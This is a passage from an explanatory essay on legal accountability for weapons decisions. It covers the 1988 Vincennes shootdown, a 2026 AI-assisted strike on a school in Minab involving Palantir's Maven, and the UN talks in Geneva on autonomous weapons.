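In the best-known test of these remedies, humans made the decisions throughout. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

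A Navy inquiry attributed the errors largely to stress and to the crew's tendency to interpret new information as evidence of the attack they expected. No individual faced punishment, and the captain later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

Relatives of some passengers sued the US government and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that such a case was a political matter unsuitable for judges, but it dismissed the claims. American law exempts the government from damages for the military's combat activities "in time of war", and the judges applied the exemption although Congress had not declared war. They extended the protection to the companies, reasoning that tort law imposes no duty of care towards the people a force directs its weapons against.

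The families therefore lost without a trial on whether Aegis had a design defect. If other courts followed this reasoning, the farm workers' families would probably lose against both the army and the swarm's manufacturer.

In 1989, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States did not admit legal liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The payment was part of a $131.8 million agreement that also settled other disputes.

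The outcome supports Crootof's complaint that victims depend on politics. The victims' families waited almost eight years, and the money came only because their government had a legal case it could drop in exchange. The outcome also weakens the idea that payments alone would change how armed forces behave. Payments averaged about $249,000 a victim, so compensating four farm workers at that rate would cost less than one Tomahawk cruise missile. To deter a rich state, war torts would need much higher payments or public findings of fault.

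It's also hard to attribute the lack of accountability to automation, because people had full control of the decision to fire on Flight 655. Stop Killer Robots may be right that accountability requires human control, but this case shows that people can have control and still not be held accountable.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with unnamed officials. When the story appeared on September 21, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report or publicly accepted responsibility. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable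 intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

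Staff entered that record into Maven, Palantir's software for combining more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. The site then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much. For reasons that aren't clear, these staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

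*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that public reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, maintains that people kept the final authority over what to attack. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, *The Washington Post* reported that an Anthropic chatbot helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that doesn't show what the chatbot contributed to the targeting of the school.

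The misclassification was years older than the operation, so the software apparently inherited it. The team's division of work also left it unclear who was checking for outdated intelligence. Central Command's specialist team for reducing civilian harm might have caught the error, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The function would have been useful in February, and it makes it harder to argue that such checks weren't feasible, although a person could have noticed a soccer pitch without new software.

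In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, which is the first duty in Article 57. It also found that the failure "went beyond negligence", which matters because negligence isn't normally enough for a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

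The White House responded that Iran was the only party to the war that had committed war crimes. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States doesn't target civilians. Even if true, that doesn't address the mission's finding about whether anyone checked.

A trial looks unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court would need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, which the United States could veto. An American military court could try individuals, but the mistake passed through analysts, database managers, planners, commanders and perhaps lawyers, and a prosecutor would have to find someone whose own failure was serious enough to prosecute.

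### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Accountability is one reason some states want a new protocol. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that these states see gaps in the law of war. Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint, which carried the story.

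On September 4 the experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. IANS, citing *The Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch, reports that the American and Russian delegations weakened the text on the last day. Among other things, they removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The final text also lacks earlier references to traceability and explainability. This omission may matter more to the farm workers' families than any general statement about responsibility, because they would need the swarm's records to prove what went wrong.

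The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had asked for stricter rules the month before. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military objectives, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

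This rule would allow the swarm to hunt tanks, though it wouldn't stop the software from mistaking a harvester for a tank. It would prohibit an autonomous attack on a barn where the enemy only stores ammunition. It wouldn't have protected the school in Minab, because people approved the target and the Tomahawks did not select their own targets.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on November 21. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". In 2028 the experts are due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including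 whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The main positions before and during the conference were:

| Who | What they wanted | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on binding rules | The technology is moving faster than diplomacy |
| ICRC | A binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons targeting people and restricts others | Users can't reliably predict or limit the effects |
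| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments | The agreed elements are ready for negotiation |
| India | More time for expert discussion | Rules shouldn't stigmatise the technology or ignore states' different security needs |
| United States | Several more years of expert work, with no mandate for a binding treaty | States first need to clarify how existing law applies |
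| Russia | No new restrictions, and each state free to choose its form of human control | Existing law applies, and these weapons could reduce harm |

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, while the American proposal allowed five years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing *The Guardian*. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept.

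Other positions are less clear. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Turkey had said so in September, but France had told the preparatory meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. RBC-Ukraine also lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. A protocol would place few limits on China if it adopted China's narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon.

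The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It urged states to find a way to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 of them had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October, A News reports.

Stop Killer Robots had already suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum. States can vote there, so a single government couldn't block a treaty, but governments that opposed it could stay out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
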